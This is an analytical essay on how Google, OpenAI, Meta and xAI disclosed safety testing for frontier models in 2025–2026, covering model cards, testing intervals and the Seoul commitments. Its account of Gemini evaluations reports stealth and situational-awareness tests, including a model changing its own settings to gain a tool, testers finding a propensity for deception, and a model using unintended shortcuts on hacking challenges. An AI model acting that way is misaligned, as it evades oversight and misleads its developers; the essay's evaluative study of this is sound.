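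There are better signs that companies watch each other when setting safety standards. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework for releasing models, and according to Kahn and Nolan the company said it would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. The rule covers releases, not model cards, but it openly ties OpenAI's caution to what its competitors do. The critics' own standard of comparison also slipped, and even DeepSeek's report on R1 could seem normal next to Grok 4. In July, Barak named DeepSeek among the companies that customarily publish safety cards, although the Future of Life Institute found nothing on safety evaluations in that report.

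Bankston told Nolan and Kahn that if companies kept failing to honour their voluntary promises, lawmakers would have to set and enforce transparency requirements. Such a law would address the race directly, because a company could no longer gain an advantage over its rivals by disclosing less.

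## The case for publishing less, or later

Google rejected the charges, and OpenAI gave a reason for publishing no safety report on GPT-4.1. xAI's defence came in a social media post by an adviser. Kahn and Nolan reported criticism of both Google's model card and Meta's Llama 4 card, but quoted no reply from Meta. These public statements were brief, but Google's technical documents contain a more developed argument for releasing a model before testing it for severe dangers.

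### Previews and model families

Previews change quickly, which is a reasonable argument for issuing only one detailed report per model family and holding it until general availability, though Google gave no argument for either practice in its May card. Six weeks after the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google issued another, which scored 75.6% on the coding test LiveCodeBench, up from 70.4%, and 83.0% on the mathematics test AIME 2025, down from 86.7%. A long report on the March version would soon have been out of date.

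Versions in a model family also have a lot in common. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) treats two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. If that first, large stage of training determines most of what a model can do, one thorough report covers most of the danger, and testers can move on to the next model.

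The preview label is a weak reason to delay a model card, because it describes how finished a product is, which makes little difference to someone who wants help with a cyberattack. All Gemini users had access to 2.5 Pro within a week of its launch, and Kahn and Nolan noted that Google was also making it widely available to American college students. Google would have had a much better reason to wait if only a few trusted partners had been testing the model.

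Google's rules have since moved in that direction. The main text of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), in force when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, did not mention previews. It required a review of the safeguards on a model that had reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL) before general availability. Version 3.1 calls for an assessment before a new frontier model's first release outside Google, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A public preview like the one in March 2025 would probably now need an assessment, but the rule does not oblige Google to publish the results.

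The 2026 framework partly addresses Bankston's worry about fine-tuned versions. When a model gets further training, Google checks whether the new version is materially more capable, and assesses it again if the gain could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. But the check uses general benchmarks, and a model fine-tuned for hacking might get ordinary scores on those. Google says it "may" add lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests.

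A bigger weakness is that Google's schedule puts the fullest report last, after people have been using the early versions for weeks or months. A developer could instead publish the long report with the first version and short updates afterwards. OpenAI did roughly this in November 2025 with its *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, which supplemented the GPT-5 card for models with largely the same safeguards.

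### Testing first and reporting later

Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that the documents would follow. It later called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". Testing first and publishing later is sound in general, because testing can stop a dangerous release, whereas a report mostly helps outsiders check the decision. A launch-day deadline for the report might also lead staff to rush the tests or neglect more useful safety work.

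These are good reasons to allow a developer a few weeks. Google's card of 16 April would have met a one-month deadline, but the dangerous-capability results would probably have missed it, since they appeared in a card dated 9 May, 45 days after the launch. Google also managed to publish performance scores on launch day, and its spokesperson's statement of 2 April did not establish that the tests for weapons and cyberattacks had been done before the launch.

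### Why Google tests at intervals

Google's argument that those tests did not need to come first depends on a safety buffer. The invented developer Alder, for example, has an alert threshold of 45% on a virology test, and Alder 2 scored 41%. Suppose Alder believes that a model becomes dangerous at 65%, and that no model will gain more than 20 points before the next round of tests. A model that scores just under 45% today would then still be below 65% at the next round, and Alder 3 could reach 61% at most. Alder can therefore release Alder 3 without testing it first, and test again when the next round is due.

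If a model reaches 45%, the reasoning no longer applies to its successors, and Alder has to look more closely, test more often or strengthen its safeguards.

Google's forecast, based on its tests of Gemini 2.0, was correct, although 2.5 Pro set off one alert. Google has changed the size of the interval and its description of the buffer since Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in May 2024.

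| Framework | When Google intends to test | Distance between the alert threshold and the CCL |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, May 2024 | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | At least one such interval |
| Version 2.0, February 2025 | "Regularly", and after an exceptional increase in capability | No figure; the May 2025 card has "significantly below" the CCL |
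| Version 3.1, April 2026 | Before a new frontier model's first release outside Google, with the exception for low-risk releases | "Marginally earlier" than the CCL |

Effective compute combines a model's size, training data, computing power and algorithmic improvements into one measure. Google estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. The 2024 version therefore gave outsiders something to check. By the time of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the framework no longer stated how long an interval was. The smaller buffer of 2026 is easier to defend, because Google now intends to assess each new frontier model before public release.

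### What a sudden jump would do

The argument fails if a model improves between tests by more than the buffer. If Alder 3 gains 30 points instead of 20, it reaches 71%. The public is then using a dangerous model, and Alder doesn't find out until the next round of tests.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google researchers, defends the assumption that this will not happen. The assumption, which the paper calls "approximate continuity", is that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, research effort and data. The paper allows for some surprises, provided they are rare, confined to a narrow skill, and not so large that a model goes from completely incapable to reliable in one step.

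Their evidence is fairly good for broad ability. They cite Ruan and colleagues, who found that a single measure resembling general competence rose smoothly as computing power increased about 100,000-fold. They also cite Owen, who could predict scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. That is reassuring about the overall trend, but 20 points is a large error for a safety buffer to cover. If Alder expected a gain of eight points, like the last one, and the actual gain was 20 points larger than that, Alder 3 would score 69% and pass the danger level.

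The evidence is weaker for particular skills, which matters because Google's CCLs concern particular domains such as cyberattacks. On most tasks where other researchers had reported sudden gains, the jump was no more than 50 points. Google's researchers found only a few leaps from guesswork to above 90%, and the two they describe came with roughly tenfold or larger increases in computing power. They argue that a real attack takes many skills, so a model that suddenly masters one will probably still fail at another. This is a plausible reason to think that a narrow jump would do limited harm, but it does not show that the model would stay below the threshold.

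Two further problems have little to do with the size of the next model. First, if AI progress is continuous, it is continuous relative to inputs such as research effort, not to time. Google's researchers think AI could speed up AI research itself, which would put much more effort into each month and make a three-month gap between tests riskier. Second, people can find ways to get more out of a model that is already public, much as outside researchers did when they reran Meta's cyber tests. Google's researchers acknowledge that if outsiders discover such a technique, users could suddenly gain capabilities that "have not passed safety testing".

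Google also promised to test after exceptional jumps in capability, which should catch some of these cases. But it had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", and its framework did not define how large a lead counts as exceptional.

Even if the argument is right, it justifies releasing a model before testing it and doesn't affect whether the results should be published. It also makes earlier results more important, since they are supposed to stand in for the new ones. According to Woodside, Google had not published its results for 2.0 either, so readers of the April card had neither set.

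### GPT-4.1 and the weaker-model argument

OpenAI published no safety report on GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that neither of those models reached OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If those stronger models are below the threshold, GPT-4.1 should be too.

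Scores Google collected for its May card support this ranking. OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-4.1 on all six benchmarks for which Google listed both. For example, o3 scored 83.3% to GPT-4.1's 66.3% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and 69.1% to 54.6% on fixing software bugs.

Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, a model in which it had found some risks below its threshold, so nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold. The o3 results make that unlikely, but the argument is incomplete because none of the six benchmarks measures help with a weapon, and a model can be weaker overall but better at one dangerous task. The argument also leaves out behaviour, since a less capable model may refuse fewer harmful requests.

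OpenAI could have addressed most of this with a page explaining its reasoning and giving a few comparative test results. It has since documented models outside its main line. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), for example, covers two voice models. Google could not make the weaker-model argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model.

### xAI's assurance

Dan Hendrycks said that xAI had run dangerous-capability tests on Grok 4, which answers the charge that the company had done no safety testing. His statement is some evidence, because as xAI's adviser he was in a position to know, and misleading people would have put his reputation in AI safety at risk. But Nolan reported no reason for withholding the results, whereas the other defences in this debate at least explain why a developer might wait or leave something out.

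### Details that could help attackers or competitors

Google made a general case against compulsory disclosure shortly before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), a submission to the Trump administration dated 13 March, the company complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. According to SunStar's *Google urges for less stringent AI copyright rules*, Google warned that disclosure rules like those in the European Union's AI Act could expose trade secrets or help adversaries jailbreak models. Fortune (2025) reported that Google also wanted an international norm under which only a company's home government would evaluate its models in depth.

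Publishing detailed safety results carries a real security risk. A full account of a biological weapons test might show an attacker which steps a model can already help with, and a fully described jailbreak can be copied. Even a score alone could do some harm by revealing which model is best at virology.

These concerns justify leaving out questions, answers and methods of attack, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold a verdict, a total score or a threshold. Google's May card, for example, gives the number of hacking challenges the model solved without printing the challenges, and refers to "key bottleneck stages" in making a weapon without naming them. Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold details of training data and model design than to withhold test scores, which reveal little about how a company built its model.

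A developer's home government could review the material that is too hazardous to publish. But the disclosure section of Google's framework, in both the 2025 and 2026 versions, commits the company only to "aim" to inform governments, and only when a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

Another of Google's arguments supports more disclosure. SunStar reported that Google opposed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, arguing that those who use a model are often better placed than its creator to assess the risks of a particular use. If so, they need the creator's findings to make that assessment.

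### Whether release day is the right moment

After the British parliamentarians published their letter about Google in August 2025, Stein-Perlman wrote that sharing information about capabilities was good but that a public release was a bad time to do it, partly because most of the risk comes from models that companies use internally. He had criticised Meta's card in April, and he thought Meta and xAI were far worse than Google at publishing results.

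A company can use its strongest model for months before releasing it. During that time the model might help build its successor or work on the company's security systems, and anyone who stole its weights could remove its safeguards. A card published at release comes too late to warn anyone about the risks during this period, and a model the company never releases may get no card at all. Reports at fixed intervals that also cover unreleased models would address these risks better.

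Google has partly accepted the premise. Its 2026 framework requires adequate safeguards for a model that reaches the critical capability level for machine-learning research, both before high-risk internal use and before release. For weapons and cyberattacks, it requires them only before external release. That makes sense if the main worry is misuse by outsiders, because most potential attackers first get access at release, and the developer of a downloadable model like Llama 4 can't withdraw it afterward. Stein-Perlman's objection is therefore strong for a model that might undermine its developer's control, but much weaker for one that might teach a novice virology.

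He also held that test results matter less than what a company does about them. A precise score is of little use if the developer ignores it, and a developer with excellent safeguards may be safe despite an alarming score. But outsiders can't judge a company's response without knowing the results. This problem remains under Google's newer rules. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary on the 2026 version, welcomes its stricter security standard but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

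## Whether the companies broke their public commitments

Most of the promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, have no deadline, so people can agree on what a company did and still disagree about whether it broke a promise. xAI committed the clearest breach by missing a fixed deadline for its safety framework. Google came close to a clear breach when it went about five months without saying whether any government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Whether late or sparse model cards broke the commitments depends more on how one interprets the text.

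### The letter to Google DeepMind

On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians sent an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accusing the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. The signatories included Des Browne, a former Defence Secretary; Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner in the House of Lords; and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford. The list in PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) has since grown to 63 names: 14 members of the House of Commons, 20 peers, two bishops, and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

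PauseAI, which campaigns for a moratorium on developing the most advanced AI, organised the letter, and its volunteers emailed their representatives to ask for signatures. According to PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), the group had already made the same three demands outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. The complaint persuaded politicians from more than ten parties, but the letter did not result from a parliamentary inquiry.

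The signatories objected that no safety report had accompanied the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, that the model card that followed lacked substantive detail about outside testing, and that Google would not tell journalists whether government bodies had taken part. They asked Google to:

1. define "deployment" as the point when the public can use a model;
2. publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models;
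3. state, for each release, which government agencies and independent testers took part, and when.

The letter's criticism is less fair on the test results than on the testers. It mentions only a "minimal" card, but Google had replaced that card on 28 April with a 17-page version that included dangerous-capability results, as TIME reported. Google had also published a longer technical report by August.

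### What Google told TIME

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson said that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had checked Gemini 2.5. Reporters had been asking since April whether Google had given the model to a government for testing.

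Google also said that the UK institute received the model only after its release on 25 March. Testing at that stage can still find dangers and help a company improve its safeguards, but it cannot affect the decision to release. TIME gave no dates for the other three testers, so they may have had the model earlier.

Google sent Fortune a similar statement, adding that it stood by its testing and reporting processes. PauseAI's page for the letter does not include a reply from Hassabis.

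### Public reporting, with no deadline

The table compares the deadlines in the Seoul text with the dates on which Google acted.

| What the companies promised | Deadline | What Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Report capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses | None | Published performance scores on launch day and a first card after 22 days |
| Be open about risk assessments and thresholds | None | Published dangerous-capability results after 34 days |
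| Assess the model's risks | Before deployment | Ran some safety tests before release; the timing of its dangerous-capability tests is unknown |
| Explain how outsiders take part, if at all | None | Mentioned unnamed outside testers after 34 days and named four after about five months |

The promise to report capabilities and limitations doesn't mention dangerous-capability tests, but the promise of openness about risk assessments requires more. In the text that AGORA reproduces, companies agree to assess whether a model has breached their thresholds and how close it is to doing so, and to be transparent about how they do this. Google didn't state in its 16 April card whether the model had breached any threshold, so the card fell short of this promise. The exceptions for hazardous or commercially sensitive information could hardly justify withholding a conclusion that Google published 12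 days later.

The 34-day delay was less clearly a breach. When the letter came out, Stein-Perlman wrote that Google had not necessarily broken a commitment, because a promise to report publicly doesn't require reporting at the time of release. He said the same of the White House commitments, and on the wording alone he was right about both.

One reply to him was that people would naturally take such a promise to mean reporting in time to be useful, which in practice means at release. This reply has some force, because without an implied time limit a company could wait years and not break the promise, and a company that wanted a grace period could have said so when it signed. But other signatories did not always publish by release day either. OpenAI took 22 days to publish its safety report on Deep Research, according to TIME, the same time Google took to publish its first card. A delay of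 a few weeks is therefore hard to call a clear breach, though a delay of many months would be much easier to condemn.

Google said at the time that the release was "experimental". According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that such releases were a limited way to gather feedback, and that Google would publish a card at the model's production launch. The parliamentarians were right to reject this argument, since Google had already opened the model to hundreds of millions of free users.

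The White House text does name dangerous-capability evaluations, so the gap in the April card is clearer under it. Nolan and Kahn judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly powerful enough for the text to cover it, and Google would have found that hard to dispute while advertising the model as the leader on common benchmarks. But the same disagreement about timing applies to this text.

### Risk assessment before deployment

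Companies agreed to assess risks "before deploying" a model, so this promise does have a deadline. The difficulty is that "assess" is broader than conducting safety tests, which is how the parliamentarians described the promise.

Google could argue that it assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro by testing Gemini 2.0 and forecasting that the next model would stay below Google's Critical Capability Levels. Google kept its promise if a forecast is enough, but it may have broken it if it had to test the new model itself for dangerous capabilities, depending on when those tests took place. The text of the commitment gives some support to the stricter reading, because it says that assessments "should" consider a model's capabilities and the results of evaluations. However, "should" is weaker than a requirement, and the text doesn't say that every evaluation must be new.

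The wording on outside testing is even softer. Assessments "should also consider" external evaluations "as appropriate", by independent evaluators, home governments or other bodies. AGORA's copy defines a home government by the location of a company's headquarters, so Google's is the US government, even though Google DeepMind is based in London. The UK institute's late access was therefore not, by itself, a breach of the Seoul text. PauseAI's background document, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, claimed only that Google had violated the "spirit" of this promise.

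Late access looks like a step backwards. In *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a commentary from the time of the pledge, Stein-Perlman noted that Google had shared an earlier Gemini model with the UK institute before deployment. Google could therefore arrange testing before a release, although the institute received only a version trained to be harmless and with its safety filters on, which makes dangerous capabilities harder to find.

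In a separate understanding from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment, which is closer to what PauseAI wanted. But in April 2024, before companies signed the Seoul commitments, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give the UK institute the access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

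### Saying who else took part

The strongest complaint against Google is that it broke its promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess risks. Stein-Perlman observed in 2024 that this promise only requires a company to say whether outsiders are involved, not to involve them. Google could have kept it by writing that no government had tested the model before release. That disclosure would have been embarrassing, but it would not have helped an attacker or revealed a trade secret.

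Google instead left the question unanswered for months. It did not reply to Nolan and Kahn in April, and its updated card of 28 April mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. PauseAI found that the technical reports Google published up to June also did not name the testers or say whether governments had been involved, and called this an explicit violation.

Google probably broke this promise between the release and late August, though someone could disagree if they read the clause as covering only its general process for assessing models, and not each model separately. That reading is Google's best defence, and Google does describe its general process in its report under the G7 code of conduct, where it says it "may use additional external evaluators" when it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level. But this doesn't tell the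 public whether outsiders do take part, and reporters had asked about a particular model.

The statement to TIME supplied much of the missing information by naming the UK institute and three other testers. It left out what each of them tested and, except for the UK institute, whether they did so before or after release.

Stein-Perlman also changed his mind after others pointed him to PauseAI's background document and the details in TIME. He apologised for criticising the letter without reading everything and agreed that, "on balance", Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments. He added that perhaps he just didn't care much about these particular commitments. His concession is consistent with his first point, because Google may have broken the promise about outsiders even if the promise to report publicly had no deadline.

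### Google's timing since the letter

Google has only partly met the parliamentarians' requests. With the pre-release assessment in its 2026 framework, Google comes close to treating public access as deployment, but the framework sets no date for publishing the results.

Google's practice in early 2026 was mixed. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode on 12 February. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, tracks companies' safety policies and asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety evaluations before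 the launch.

A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, without repeating the earlier 22-day wait. Gallagher took the release as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed them to its predecessor's evaluations. But Google said Deep Think ran on the older model, and a large jump in one score doesn't prove otherwise.

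### The same promises applied to Meta and xAI

Meta published its Llama 4 card on release day but withheld the results of its chemical and biological tests, which fell short of its promise to be open about risk assessments. The card also did not name any outside testers or say that there were none, so, as with Google, it is unclear whether outsiders tested the model.

Unlike Google, Meta could argue that its model was not a frontier model and that the promises therefore didn't apply to it. The Seoul text covers only models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. On GPQA Diamond, Llama 4 Maverick scored about 14 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come out 11 days earlier. The July 2023 White House text would allow a similar argument. Whether Meta broke its commitments thus depends on their scope as well as on how much detail "transparency" requires.

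xAI took 42 days to publish a card for Grok 4, but this also broke no commitment on timing, because xAI signed only the Seoul text, which sets no reporting deadline.

xAI briefly followed the commitment text on outside involvement by naming the UK AI Security Institute as an outside tester in the first version of its Grok 4 card. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI removed the institute's name on 21 or 22 August, a day or two after the date on the card, without announcing the change. The revised card still relied on "third-party testing" for a claim about cyberattacks but no longer identified the tester. The institute may have had a good reason to want its name removed, but xAI gave no explanation.

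The clearest breach concerns xAI's safety framework. Every signatory had pledged to publish a framework with thresholds for severe risks by the February 2025 summit in France. The Midas Project (2025) reported that month that most signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of this pledge.

xAI did publish something in time, but it was a draft. xAI (2025) wrote that the draft would apply only to "future models not currently in development", and that it would set the thresholds in a later version. In place of each threshold it printed a placeholder such as "X%", followed by an example figure. A company that has not yet chosen its thresholds has not set them out, so xAI missed the Seoul deadline even though it had published a document with the right title.

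xAI then set itself a second deadline by promising an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May. xAI (2025) dated the finished framework 20 August, 102 days late. Gallagher describes the delay as six months because she counts from the Seoul deadline in February. xAI released Grok 4 in between, 60 days after its own deadline had passed, with only the draft in place.

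## Whether Google's later documents added depth

Google disclosed much more in its later documents than in its thin card of 16 April 2025, though the improvement was uneven. It released an expanded card with dangerous-capability results on 28 April. It then published a 25-page report on severe risks for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and one of more than 90 pages for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Between those two reports, it issued several cards that gave conclusions about severe harm but few or no scores.

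The table applies the disclosure checklist to three of these documents.

| Question | Gemini 2.5 Pro card, 9 May 2025 version | Gemini 3 Pro report, November 2025 | Gemini 3.7 Flash card, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which dangers? | CBRN, cyberattacks, machine-learning research, deceptive alignment | The same, plus harmful manipulation | The same as in November 2025 |
| How? | A description of each test | A fuller description, including tools and number of attempts | Brief mentions of expert testing and studies with people |
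| What score? | Scores in all areas, though the CBRN verdict rests on expert judgement | Scores in all areas, with the same reliance on judgement for CBRN | None |
| What baseline? | Earlier Gemini models, and humans on some tests | The same, plus internet search for CBRN | Internet search for CBRN, an earlier Gemini model for stealth |
| What threshold? | A verdict without a cut-off | A verdict without a cut-off | A verdict without a cut-off |
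| Who checked which version? | Unnamed outsiders, with no results | Mostly unnamed outsiders, with summaries of what they found in "a similar earlier version" | No mention of outsiders |

### The expanded card and the cyber warning

The results below come from the 9 May revision of the expanded card and concern the March version of the model.

Google tested the model on two sets of hacking challenges. In the first, the model had to break into a simulated server and find hidden information. The second covered four skills an attacker needs: researching a target, building tools, using them and staying hidden. Google considered easy challenges suitable for a college student, medium ones for a graduate student and hard ones for an experienced professional.

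| Challenges solved | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into simulated servers | 75 of 76 | 10 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Key attack skills | 6 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 12 |

These results triggered the alert for Cyber Uplift Level 1. At the time, Google defined this Critical Capability Level (CCL) as help that cuts the cost of a high-impact attack at least tenfold compared with using 2024 AI technology. Google judged that the model had not reached the level, because it still failed most of the hard challenges, but thought a revision "in the next few months" might reach it.

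People had therefore used the model for at least 34 days before they could learn of the warning. Most users probably lost nothing by the delay, but it mattered more to people who defend computer systems, who could have used the time to prepare for cheaper attacks. The warning was about future versions, and the next one came out on 6 May, eight days after the expanded card, whereas a warning at launch would have given defenders six weeks.

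The weapons results were harder to interpret. Google charted the model's scores on multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry, and had experts judge its answers to open questions about biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The answers were often more detailed and accurate than those of earlier models, but they did not consistently get a user past the hardest steps. Google left open questions about chemical weapons to outside testers and did not publish their results, so readers had little evidence for the chemical part of its CBRN verdict.

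To test the model's machine-learning research ability, Google used five of the seven challenges in RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, and left out two that need internet access. The model's average normalized score was 0.73, where 1 is the score of a good human-written solution. Google had recalculated this score using the scoring method of METR, whose researchers created the test. Elsewhere in the card, Google put the model's average performance at "roughly 10-30%" of a human expert's, but did not explain how the two figures relate.

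In the tests for deceptive alignment, the model passed 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 situational-awareness challenges. In the stealth challenges, it had to pursue a hidden aim without getting caught. In one of the situational-awareness challenges, it had to notice that it lacked a tool and change its own settings to get access. Google concluded that the model had not reached a critical capability level (CCL) in any of the four areas.

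### Different scores for the same model

Google's changes to its refusal tests raised the March model's reported improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro on text prompts from 3.6 percentage points to 7.0, and cut its reported gain in following instructions safely from 12.6 points to 4.3. A reader who compared the two cards without noticing the new tests could have concluded that the same model had become safer and worse at following instructions within a month.

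Later cards fixed one fault by comparing each model with a more recent baseline. In August 2025, for example, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think broke the rules on text prompts 16.3 percentage points less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. This means 2.5 Pro broke them on at least 16.3% of the prompts in that test. Google had called 2.5 Pro's violation rates "low" in a separate set of tests, so the prompts or the grading must have differed a great deal.

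In August 2026, Google was still publishing only the changes, not the rates. It also keeps revising the tests, so nobody can add up the changes to see how much the models have improved since 2025.

The same problem affects the hacking scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 technical report, the longer document it had promised in April, is dated 17 June 2025. By August, Google had made a few of the report's hacking challenges more realistic and therefore harder, which lowered older models' scores.

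### Deep Think and the first weapons alert

The 1 August 2025 card for Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that works on several lines of reasoning at once, contained a more serious warning. Google found that the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons and could not rule out that it had reached the CCL itself.

That judgement came mainly from 15 experts, eight from Google and seven from outside it. They worked through attack scenarios as attackers with few resources. Google then asked them how much the model would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They estimated that the model gave "substantial uplift" in some parts of an attack, compared with web searches.

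Google withheld the details of the scenarios to prevent misuse, which is easy to defend. But it also did not publish the experts' estimates, and it could have given a range for the time saved without describing any of the steps.

Google released the model with extra safeguards, including filters on dangerous answers, monitoring for misuse and the ability to disable accounts. It had rightly tested the model's capabilities without these safeguards. Outside testers had given Google only interim results on weapons and cyberattacks, and were still testing for deceptive alignment.

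Even with those gaps, the document was far more candid than the 16 April card. In it, Google disclosed that the model it was releasing might have reached a dangerous level, and explained how it was responding.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the separate report

Google said in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that the card included more essential information than previous ones, referring to training data, distribution and intended uses. It put the details on severe harm in a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

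The report explains how Google connects test scores to real attacks. For cyberattacks, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging incidents of the previous 15 years. Experts estimated the cost of each stage of an attack, and Google estimated how much of that work AI might automate. The earlier cards reported how many challenges a model solved but gave readers less help in judging how those results might affect an attacker's costs.

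Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older set, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It used unintended shortcuts on two of the 11, but Google's experts counted them as solved because they thought the model could probably have solved them properly. Since the model had solved nearly all of the older set, Google then tested it on 13 new challenges that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google concluded that it had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL.

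The verdict therefore depends heavily on the newer set, about which Google published much less. A score of 0 out of 13 could mean that the model failed early in every attack, or completed most stages of each one and failed at the last. Those results would have very different implications for the next model.

Comparisons with earlier models are also unreliable. Google counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds in at least one attempt, and it gave newer models more attempts, which can raise scores sharply without any change in ability. For example, a model with a 2% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt would have an 18% chance of getting credit with 10 attempts, the low end of the range for the Gemini 2.0 models. With 75 attempts, the number for Gemini 3 Pro, it would have a 78% chance.

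Gemini 3 Pro also got more time to work on each problem and extra tools, including web search. Google acknowledged that these changes prevent a strict comparison, and said it cared more about measuring the newest models accurately. This priority makes sense for safety because a real attacker can also try many times. But rerunning one older model under the new conditions would have shown how much of the gain came from the changes to the test.

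Gemini 3 Pro's apparent decline on the stealth challenges may only reflect a change in the test set. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 2 of 5 challenges, while Gemini 3 Pro passed 1 of 4 after Google dropped one that earlier models could already solve. If Gemini 3 Pro could solve that challenge too, it would also have scored 2 of 5 on the old set.

The report covered outside testing better than the earlier cards, because Google summarised what the testers found in each area. On chemical and biological weapons, they found that the model might save time for technically trained people but gave others little help, and sometimes made things worse. Testers looking for deception found a "substantial propensity" for it in certain limited circumstances. Google thought this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not good enough at stealth.

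Google did not name these testers in the report. The only outside organization it named in connection with testing was Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a laboratory trial of whether AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with biological work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that he saw no indication of who the testers were, and that known institutions could have confirmed the basic facts at release. His objection is fair, because Google had named four Gemini 2.5 testers to TIME that August and so had no general rule against naming them.

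### How new definitions affected the weapons alert

Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold in August 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it in November. On 22 September, Google DeepMind (2025) published the third version of its safety framework, which redefined the CCLs.

Under the old definition, a model reached the CBRN level if it gave someone with few resources a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". Under the new one, its help to people with low to medium resources has to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do.

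Suppose that one in every 1,000 attempts to build a certain weapon succeeds without AI, and two in 1,000 succeed with a model's help. Under the old definition, the question is whether doubling the odds is a substantial increase in ability. Under the new one, Google also has to consider how many people would try. If almost nobody would, it could conclude that the extra harm was small despite the doubled odds.

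The new definition is closer to what the public cares about, and it is stricter in one respect because it includes people with medium resources. But it makes the verdict depend on estimates that Google calls "highly uncertain", because there are few past attacks to learn from. The new definitions also contain fewer numbers. Google removed the tenfold cost reduction from the cyber level and the twofold speed-up it had given as an example for AI research.

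Google acknowledged that the new definition affected the CBRN result and said the updated framework was better calibrated to real-world harm. The definition may not be the only reason the result changed. Google's experts found only minimal uplift from Gemini 3 Pro, and Deep Think used more computing power per answer than an ordinary model. But Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a set of biology laboratory questions and about as well on virology. Google did not report whether Gemini 3 Pro would have set off the old alert, so readers cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the definition.

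In the same report, Google said further analysis had shown that Deep Think was below the CCL after all, but it did not publish that analysis.

The alerts since April 2025 look like this:

| Model | Date of document | CBRN alert reached? | Cyber alert reached? | Number of hacking challenges solved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 April 2025, revised by 9 May | No | Yes | Given |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Given |
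| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | No, under new definition | Yes | Given |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | No | Yes | Not given |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not given |

The CBRN alert returned in 2026, so a model could still trigger it under the new definition. The 2026 alert may also be more serious than the earlier one, because Google's April 2026 framework moved alert thresholds closer to the CCLs. If Google applied those thresholds to Gemini 3.7 Flash, the model was probably closer to the CCL than an alert would have implied a year earlier.

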